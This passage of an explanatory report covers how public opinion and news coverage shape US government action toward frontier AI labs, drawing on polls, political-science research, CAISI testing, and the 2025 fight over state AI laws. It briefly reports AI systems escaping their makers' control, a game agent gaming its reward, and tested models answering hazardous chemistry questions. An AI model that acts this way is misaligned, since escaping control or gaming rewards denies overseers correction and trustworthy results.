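# How public opinion and media attention shape government relations with frontier AI labs

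## Who deals with AI companies in government, and how attention can reach them

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments buy from them, regulate them, sue them and compete to host them. During 2025 and 2026 the US government treated individual labs differently from one another, and sometimes reversed itself within months. Over the same period AI became a regular subject of news coverage, podcasts and campaign speeches. Lobbyists, security agencies and campaign strategists also tried to influence the government, and often pushed in the same direction as public attention, so attention alone may not explain how it treated the labs.

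This report seeks to explain official action, meaning any act by a public body that changes a company's position, such as a contract, ban, order, law, investigation or lawsuit.

### What each side wants

Military demand is the government's most concrete interest. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Civilian agencies want the same models for office work and software. The government can also attach political conditions to its purchases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that bars federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases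 or social agendas".

Officials also want economic growth and a lead over rival states, above all China. They want safety too, though in federal documents this mostly means national security. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI (Federal Register, 2026) commits the government to work with companies on hardening computer systems against attack and protecting American technology from theft. These aims conflict. A department that depends on a lab's model has reason to avoid damaging the lab, but also to resent any limits the lab puts on the model's use.

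The labs want government contracts, which bring revenue and a kind of endorsement. They also need advanced chips, electricity and permits for data centers. Most would like light rules or, failing that, a single national set of rules instead of fifty state ones. Some ask for more government involvement. OpenAI, for example, urged policymakers to give the federal testing center more money and support. Critics of such requests suspect regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interest, for instance by backing tests that only large firms can afford.

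### The tools and who holds them

| Tool | Who controls it in the United States | What it does to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Each department; the General Services Administration negotiates for many civilian agencies | Gives or withholds revenue and sets conditions of use |
| Supply chain risk designation | The Secretary of War for defense work; the heads of Homeland Security, War and national intelligence for wider exclusions | Bars a supplier from some or all defense or federal work on security grounds |
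| Export controls | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | Requires a license to supply certain technology to foreigners |
| Executive orders | The president | Directs federal agencies, within powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted |
| Statutes | Congress and the president; state legislatures and governors | Creates duties, liability and budgets |
| Investigations | The Federal Trade Commission, congressional committees, state attorneys general | Forces disclosure and can lead to a settlement or lawsuit |
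| Lawsuits | The Justice Department and state attorneys general, with judges deciding | Imposes damages, penalties or changes of conduct |
| Meetings | The president, cabinet members and their staff | Gives or denies a hearing, and signals favor |

How public attention can influence the use of a policy tool depends partly on who controls it. A statute needs majorities in two chambers, while an executive order needs only one signature. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, but the officials who write export rules are not elected.

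Agencies that write binding rules usually have to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them before finalizing the rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets to see who supplied regulators with evidence. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than those from other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against the idea that industry captures AI policy by filling the public record with technical material. It does not show what companies achieve in private meetings, which produce no docket.

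Presidents have increasingly acted through executive orders instead. In December 2025 President Trump signed one targeting state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*. An executive order cannot by itself preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law.

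Government officials and AI companies also conduct much of their relationship through personal contact. On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. That day he also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*). The force therefore brings several of the tools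 in the table closer to one office.

### CAISI, the testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government by agreement with their makers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it as CAISI in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the September 2026 order, but most of the events of 2025 and 2026 took place under the name CAISI.

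CAISI's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities and signed agreements with the other three companies in May 2026. A lab typically gives the center access to a model before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies may take part. By May 2026 the center had finished more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

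The tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Outside firms help build the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale AI tested roughly 30 frontier models with 600 chemistry questions on a subject the government chose. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that could serve harmful ends.

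CAISI has no power to stop a release. According to its official description on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it is also industry's main point of contact in government and is supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. These duties fit a little awkwardly with its testing work.

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. One director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and by November the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to suit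 the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center money and standing.

### The vocabulary of attention

Publicity might matter through what political scientists and communication scholars call agenda-setting and framing. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people treat as important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), after finding that 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of the 1968 election almost exactly as the news media did. Framing concerns how people see an issue once it has their attention. *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993), by Robert Entman, defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them prominent, so that a particular diagnosis or remedy seems to follow. In one well-known experiment,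 viewers were more tolerant of a Ku Klux Klan rally when the news presented it as a matter of free speech rather than a threat to public order.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they take. Most Americans favor background checks on gun buyers, for example, but relatively few choose a candidate on that basis. Salience can jump after a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined this as a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at nearly the same time. One example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year, after more than a decade of deadlock.

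Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for issues that voters pay little attention to, where organized business usually has the advantage. Corporate takeover rules are the standard example. Jawboning is government pressure on a private party through public statements or threats, without formal use of legal power. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy denounced a rise in steel prices, and the companies withdrew it within days. Officials who go further and punish a company for its speech may violate the First Amendment, a question central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

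### Does policy follow opinion?

The classic American study is Page and Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They used polls from 1935 to 1979 to identify 357 significant changes in what the public wanted, then checked whether policy later moved the same way. Where policy moved at all, it went in the public's direction about two thirds of the time, and more often when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They judged that opinion influenced policy more than policy influenced opinion, but warned against concluding that American government is responsive in all cases. Influence is hard to establish partly because a war or a recession can move voters and politicians at once, with neither group following the other.

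Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model treats the relationship as a loop. Let *P\** be the amount of policy the public wants and *P* the amount it has. The public's demand for change is then

*R* = *P\** − *P*.

If people want ten units of regulation and have six, the signal is four. If lawmakers then supply three more, the signal falls to one, even though people still want ten. A drop in support for "more regulation" after a new law may therefore mean that the law satisfied people, not that they turned against regulation. Soroka and Wlezien tested the model in *Degrees of Democracy*, using budgets and polls in 19 policy areas across the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that governments adjusted spending in response to opinion, and that opinion also adjusted in response to spending. The strength of each effect varied with the salience of the policy area and the design of the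 institutions.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found that the views of affluent Americans and interest groups predicted whether the federal government adopted a policy, while those of the average citizen had almost no effect of their own. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed federal policies to estimate the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income. They put both sets of views and the positions of major interest groups into one statistical model to predict whether the government adopted each policy within four years. Proposals favored by one in five affluent people passed about 18 percent of the time, and those favored by four in five passed about 45 percent of the time.

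Critics answered that income groups rarely want different things, which makes their influence hard to separate. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53 percent of those. Enns and Wlezien had earlier shown in *Who Gets Represented?* that the general policy mood of different income groups rises and falls together. This shared movement explained about 84 percent of the variation, and differences between the groups explained about 12 percent. Gilens and Page reply that citizens who win only when richer people agree with them do not have much power. The criticism applies less to the finding on interest groups, which is more relevant to AI companies.

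Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines when such groups win. It compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers generally got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid no attention. Politicians and reporters deferred to managers' expertise and had little to gain by learning the subject themselves. Business found it much harder to control policy on executive pay, which does anger voters. Some AI policy also gets little public attention. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it in September. But the managers Culpepper studied largely agreed among themselves, while AI labs compete and sometimes lobby against each other. Low public attention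 may therefore help the industry, but we can't tell from it which company will benefit most.

These studies all cover general policies over years, not decisions made within a week against one named company, so their averages are only a rough guide to such decisions.

### Five routes from attention to action

In democratic theory, public opinion influences officials through the threat of electoral defeat. Soroka and Wlezien give the example of Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol that a member of Parliament owed them judgment, not obedience. He neglected their merchants' concerns, and by 1780 he had no hope of reelection. The threat works only on people who face voters, and only if voters care. James Stimson argues in *Tides of Consent* that opinion rarely matters, because the public seldom cares enough to act on it. If the threat is working, elected officials should be the ones who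 act, and they should act more as an election approaches.

Attention can also work through a leader's personal views, even without majority support. One commentator or friend may be enough if the president is listening. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that television commentators had a strong effect on the public's policy preferences, while interest groups tended to push opinion the other way. These findings are averages over many viewers, so they cannot show whether presidents respond to commentators as the public does.

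Sometimes officials already want to act, and media coverage gives them a justification. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described advocates who keep a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Publicity may then determine the timing and wording of a measure that was coming anyway. Plans that predate the coverage are a sign of this.

It is hard to separate the effect of a focusing event from the effect of its news coverage. In September 2026, Trump asked the labs for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The incidents were real, and an official who had read only a classified briefing, and none of the coverage, might have asked for the same.

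Pressure through customers or staff reaches the government indirectly, by changing what the company does. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and the government had to adapt.

### How to tell whether attention caused an act

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If officials had made a decision before the coverage began, the coverage did not cause it. Coverage that came first is only weak evidence of influence, since many other things also happened before the decision. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, calls this kind of check a hoop test, meaning that an explanation must pass it to survive but gains little support from passing.

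Documents and testimony can provide stronger evidence. An internal message in which an official links the decision to a broadcast comes close to what Van Evera calls a smoking gun. Public explanations are less trustworthy because officials choose them with an audience or a judge in mind. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments involved no change to the binding text. Its author concluded that agencies mention comments partly to build a record that will hold up in court. Officials may quote a press article in an order for the same reason.

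The best rival explanation also needs to be stated in its strongest form, and it has to meet the same standard of proof. For a ban, it might be a security finding or a contract dispute, and for a favorable rule, lobbying. Tran and colleagues repeat political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule which matches one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. The same caution applies to an order that matches a commentator's wishes, since the match does not establish that the commentator brought it about.

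The best way to check whether attention led the government to act against a company is usually to compare it with a similar company that didn't get the attention. If two labs had the same contract terms or the same safety failure, and the government acted only against the one in the headlines, attention becomes a much more plausible explanation. But close matches are rare because there are so few frontier labs, and the lab in the headlines is often there because it did something the others did not. The comparison should also include loud campaigns that led to no official act, since looking only at punished companies would make publicity seem more powerful than it is.

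## What the public thinks of AI and AI companies

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it more strictly. Universities, news organizations and advocacy groups all found this in 2026 polls, usually among Republicans as well as Democrats. But few voters rank AI among the issues they care about most, so it is unclear how much elected officials have to fear from these majorities.

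### The main polls of 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, using a panel designed to represent the country. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that roughly eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation.

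Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults on almost the same days, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It found that 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for what companies should do, 47 percent said they should slow down, and 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Three in four had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that the results came out a day after Trump announced the companies' voluntary accord, which includes outside safety assessments. The accord includes some of what respondents favored, but it doesn't require companies to do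 any of it.

In October, the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans through a national panel. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, reports that 76 percent of respondents, and 73 percent of those who use AI every day, thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. On data centers, 71 percent did not trust big tech companies at all to do what is best for society, and 59 percent felt the same about the national government. Many people therefore seem to want more regulation from a government they distrust.

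Other pollsters got similar answers. In a Fox News poll in May, 77 percent of registered voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). In July, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a government-designed test of developers and for a federal agency to regulate AI, which would have powers that CAISI lacks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 57 percent of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, and 54 percent thought the same of Congress. A third of Republicans agreed about the administration, according to a Chinese-language report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

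### Polls by advocacy groups

Advocacy groups also commission polls, and they choose the questions with a goal in mind. The AI Policy Institute, for example, exists to persuade the public and policymakers of the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the group's February survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Ohio, Georgia and Alaska. The sample is large, and the group published its full results, but the results apply only to those eight states.

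Advocacy groups can also slant their summaries of polls. The consumer group Public Citizen collected dozens of polls by other organizations and told lawmakers in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI development. Neutral polls support a milder conclusion. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

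Public Citizen's list includes a January 2024 AI Policy Institute question that asked voters about a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The question gave respondents only a reason to agree, and 76 percent preferred that candidate. In an April 2025 poll for the news outlet Center Square, also on the list, 64 percent of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. Wording may not account for the whole 12-point difference, since the polls are more than a year apart and ask different things.

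Polls do not always favor their sponsor's position. In September 2026, Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate and a target of AI industry spending, launched an organization with a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Only half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Although the sponsor had good reason to want a high figure, this was 14 points below the AP-NORC result.

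### How wording moves the figures

Whether a pollster offers a "not sure" option makes a large difference. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked about Trump's handling of AI policy. It found 19 percent approving, 52 percent disapproving and 29 percent not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, taken less than two weeks later, nearly everyone took a side, and 31 percent approved while 67 percent disapproved. One poll therefore yields a narrow majority against the president and the other a majority of two thirds. Yet the margin hardly moved:

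52 − 19 = 33 points in the first poll, and 67 − 31 = 36 points in the second.

Some of the difference may arise because one poll sampled likely voters and the other sampled all adults. Still, the comparison suggests that a poll without a "not sure" option can overstate how many people hold a view while getting the balance between the two sides about right.

Trust in the parties on AI also looks different when a poll lets people reject both. A New York Times/Siena poll in September found that 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, treated this as a possible opening for Republicans, since AI was the only issue where they led. An AP-NORC poll let people reject both parties, and 39 percent did, while 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

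Offering a middle option in a poll can also shrink a majority. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026), CNN's September poll found that three quarters of Americans were more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), which asked about AI in daily life, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Another 37 percent said they were equally concerned and excited, an answer that would be hard to fit into a question with only two options.

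Polls can mislead even when their results match. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in September. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure. Among the other 84 percent, three-quarters said too quickly. Either opinion softened between February and September, or people without an opinion tended to choose "about right" when they had to answer.

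### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January 2026. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

AI remained low on most lists of voters' priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two. In the poll for Bores's group in September, after weeks of alarming news, AI still came last of 13 issues.

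AI seems more important to voters when polls don't make them choose between issues. In the CNN poll of 1,206 adults on September 16 and 17, 64 percent of registered voters said AI and data centers would be very important in the midterm elections, according to a Korean report, 김 (2026), *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*. Respondents could also call the economy, health care and any other issue very important. Voters have to weigh issues against each other when they choose a candidate, so the top-two question is probably a better guide to what will decide an election. But it may miss local disputes, such as one over a nearby data center, that matter intensely to a few voters. Opposition to a new data center in respondents' own communities rose from 65 to 72 percent between Quinnipiac's March and September polls.

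### Differences between the parties

Majorities of both parties favor caution and regulation, but the gap between them varies a lot by question. YouGov (2026) found one of the smallest gaps in late spring.

| Position, with month in 2026 | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June) | YouGov | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (September) | *Trump and AI* | 80 | 73 | 7 |
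| The government does too little to regulate AI (October) | USC | 86 | 68 | 18 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly (October) | Reuters/Ipsos | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | AP-NORC | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI (September) | CNN/SSRS | 85 | 63 | 22 |

Questions about what the government is doing may divide people more because a Republican president leads it. This can't explain the difference between the two questions about pace, where the partisan gap was 5 points in late spring and 22 in September. Different pollsters asked them, which may account for the whole difference. But Trump also spent part of September attacking people who warn about AI, and some Republicans may have followed him. If so, the administration's position partly shaped public opinion, and public opinion can't be treated as an independent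 cause of that position.

### Preferences in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey that made people weigh several features of AI governance at once, which general questions about safety or innovation don't do. The survey was conducted in December 2025 and covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with about 2,000 in each country. In a conjoint experiment, respondents repeatedly chose between two hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's appeal.

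Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each. The effect of safety was similar whether the proposals concerned workplaces, policing or warfare. The split between safety and innovation was much less lopsided than the 76 to 12 percent in *Trump and AI*. The two measures are in different units, but many people evidently accept a proposal that favors innovation when they like the rest of it.

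Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety, along with Britons and Germans. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries wanted international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, which stresses innovation and industry-led rules, is the worst fit for public preferences, including those of Americans.

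They also compared ordinary respondents with an elite group of highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs. The elite group favored safety less strongly and government authority more strongly. If Gilens and Page are right that policy follows the preferences of the affluent, officials may be responding to a weaker demand for safety than national polls suggest. But the elite group still favored safety, so this difference would not by itself explain a policy that puts innovation first.

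### News coverage and opinion

News organizations in different countries stress different dangers of AI. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. After checking samples by hand, they used a language model to extract 36,793 negative effects of AI from 12,385 articles and sort them into seven kinds of risk. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of South African articles, 37 percent of American articles and 25 percent of Israeli articles. Failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems appeared in 20 percent of American articles.

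Within the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-wing raised discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles, compared with 25 percent for left-wing outlets. But right-wing outlets complained of models that disfavored conservatives, while left-wing outlets described, for example, mortgage software that treated applicants of color unfairly. The most common risk in right-wing coverage was misuse by malicious actors, which included officials seeking to "make AI woke".

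These differences are real but modest. Cramér's V measures association on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The published test results imply values of about 0.12 for the link between an outlet's politics and its coverage of discrimination, and 0.07 for the link between country and coverage of socioeconomic harms. Right-wing outlets also supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles, and the sample excluded paywalled articles.

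The July 2025 order against "ideological biases" in government AI took up the complaint about "woke" models. Media coverage of the complaint came before the order, so it could have influenced the order, but the timing alone does not prove that it did. Politicians may just as easily have prompted the coverage as responded to it, and the study does not trace who took the complaint from whom.

Coverage of what AI can do for people is often favorable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, studied 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so over time, with little discussion of risks. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from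 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in summer 2023, then stayed at about that level. Health is only one subject, but the contrast casts doubt on any simple theory that people adopt the tone of what they read and watch.

Neither study measured what readers thought afterwards. To do that, researchers would have to assign people different stories at random, as in the Ku Klux Klan experiment, and then ask them about regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the proposals but gave everyone the same balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Respondents who saw AI as riskier favored safety more strongly. This is equally consistent with alarming coverage raising support for regulation and with cautious people both fearing AI and wanting rules.

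Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers barely changed, with 53 percent expecting more harm in September, despite the summer's incidents with AI agents and several public warnings of catastrophe. The comparison is rough, but the news may have made people think about AI more without changing their opinion of it, as agenda-setting theory would predict.

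### Do people have settled views?

Some observers doubt that poll majorities on AI mean much, because most people have not thought about the policies. In April 2025, 54 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) that they did not know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), a third of Americans were not sure whether the United States or China was ahead in AI. When Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in early 2026 how AI would affect government efficiency, 17 percent were not sure and another 28 percent expected good and bad effects in equal measure. Differences by age are also inconsistent across polls. YouGov found adults under 45 somewhat more relaxed about AI's pace than older adults, while AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried than those over 60.

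The objection is weaker against people's general attitude toward AI. Pew's figure for concern has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in four surveys since 2023, which would be odd if people were answering at random. Pollsters with different methods and politics find support for more regulation, and heavy users of AI support it too. The public seems to have a settled preference for caution but much less settled views on which agency or law should provide it.

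That leaves officials a lot of discretion. The rise in concern since 2022 has been large and lasting, but Page and Shapiro also linked responsive policy to salience, which AI still lacks. Voters also have no obvious party to reward. In 2024 the political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". In 2026, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

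Such indifference can end quickly. Jain points to abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the same survey, worried that AI would matter to voters in the same way only after a crisis.

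## The fight over state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most American rules for it come from the states. Between 2016 and mid-2025, 43 states enacted 131 AI laws, according to Stanford researchers cited by The Markup (2025). State laws cover faked videos, hiring software, chatbots and, more recently, the safety plans of frontier labs. In 2025 the White House and much of the technology industry tried to stop states from enforcing such laws. Congress twice refused to block enforcement, and President Trump then tried to do so by executive order.

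### The ten-year moratorium

The attempt began with a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the clause as the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's "AI czar", also supported it. The House passed the bill by one vote in May 2025. In early June Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. CNN (2025) reported that she then threatened to oppose the final bill unless the Senate removed the clause.

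Up to that point the clause was close to a pure case of quiet politics, since even a member who voted for it had not noticed it. It became much harder to pass once people had heard of it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) notes that many Republican-run states had AI laws to protect. In their letter, the Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and objected to "one small portion" that would undo the states' work against misuse of AI. The Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the clause, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attacked it on his *War Room* broadcast.

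In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, had changed the ban so that states would have to suspend their AI laws only if they wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that this would undermine laws such as her state's ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to imitate musicians' voices without permission. On June 29, she accepted a compromise: a five-year pause that would exempt laws protecting children online and people's names, images and voices.

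The compromise lasted about a day. Critics objected to new wording that barred even exempt laws from placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements against the deal, the youth group Design It For Us warned of loopholes that could weaken protections for young people. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies. Late on Monday, Blackburn withdrew her support. According to Axios (2025), she said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and that Congress should pass national protections for children and privacy before blocking state ones.

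Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Inside Privacy, so even Cruz voted against his own measure. The count exaggerates how strongly senators opposed it. Republicans held 53 seats and every Democrat was against the clause, so four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the remaining supporters probably saw little point in voting for a clause that was going to fail.

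Public attention partly explains Blackburn's reversal. The text of the compromise did not change between Sunday and Monday, but by Monday people had reacted to it. Blackburn also had voters to consider, since she entered the race for governor of Tennessee five weeks later. But most of the pressure came from organized groups and state officials. Governors and attorneys general would have defended their powers without any press coverage, and Tennessee's music industry is an organized lobby. Few voters probably knew the clause existed. The groups publicized it, and Republican senators could then expect to hear about it from their constituents.

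### California passes a law on frontier labs

California, meanwhile, was finishing a bill aimed at the labs themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier one, SB 1047, in September 2024 after a loud national argument. It would have exposed developers to liability for catastrophes and required them to be able to shut their models down. Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors supported it, while most of the industry opposed it. The new bill, SB 53, is narrower, requiring the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protecting employees who report dangers. Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

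Compromise seems to have mattered more than publicity here. Newsom vetoed the bill that got heavy newspaper coverage. The next year he signed a milder one, which drew on a report by experts he had appointed and got much less attention. The earlier argument may have made it awkward for him to veto a safety bill two years in a row, but that is a guess about his motives.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

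On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, published the text of a talk to a conference in Berkeley, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared people facing AI to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes. But with AI, Clark wrote, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He expected rapid progress and was afraid of it, partly because AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend. His example was a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which a program steering a boat in a video game kept crashing and catching fire to collect points, and never finished the race. Clark also worried that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors.

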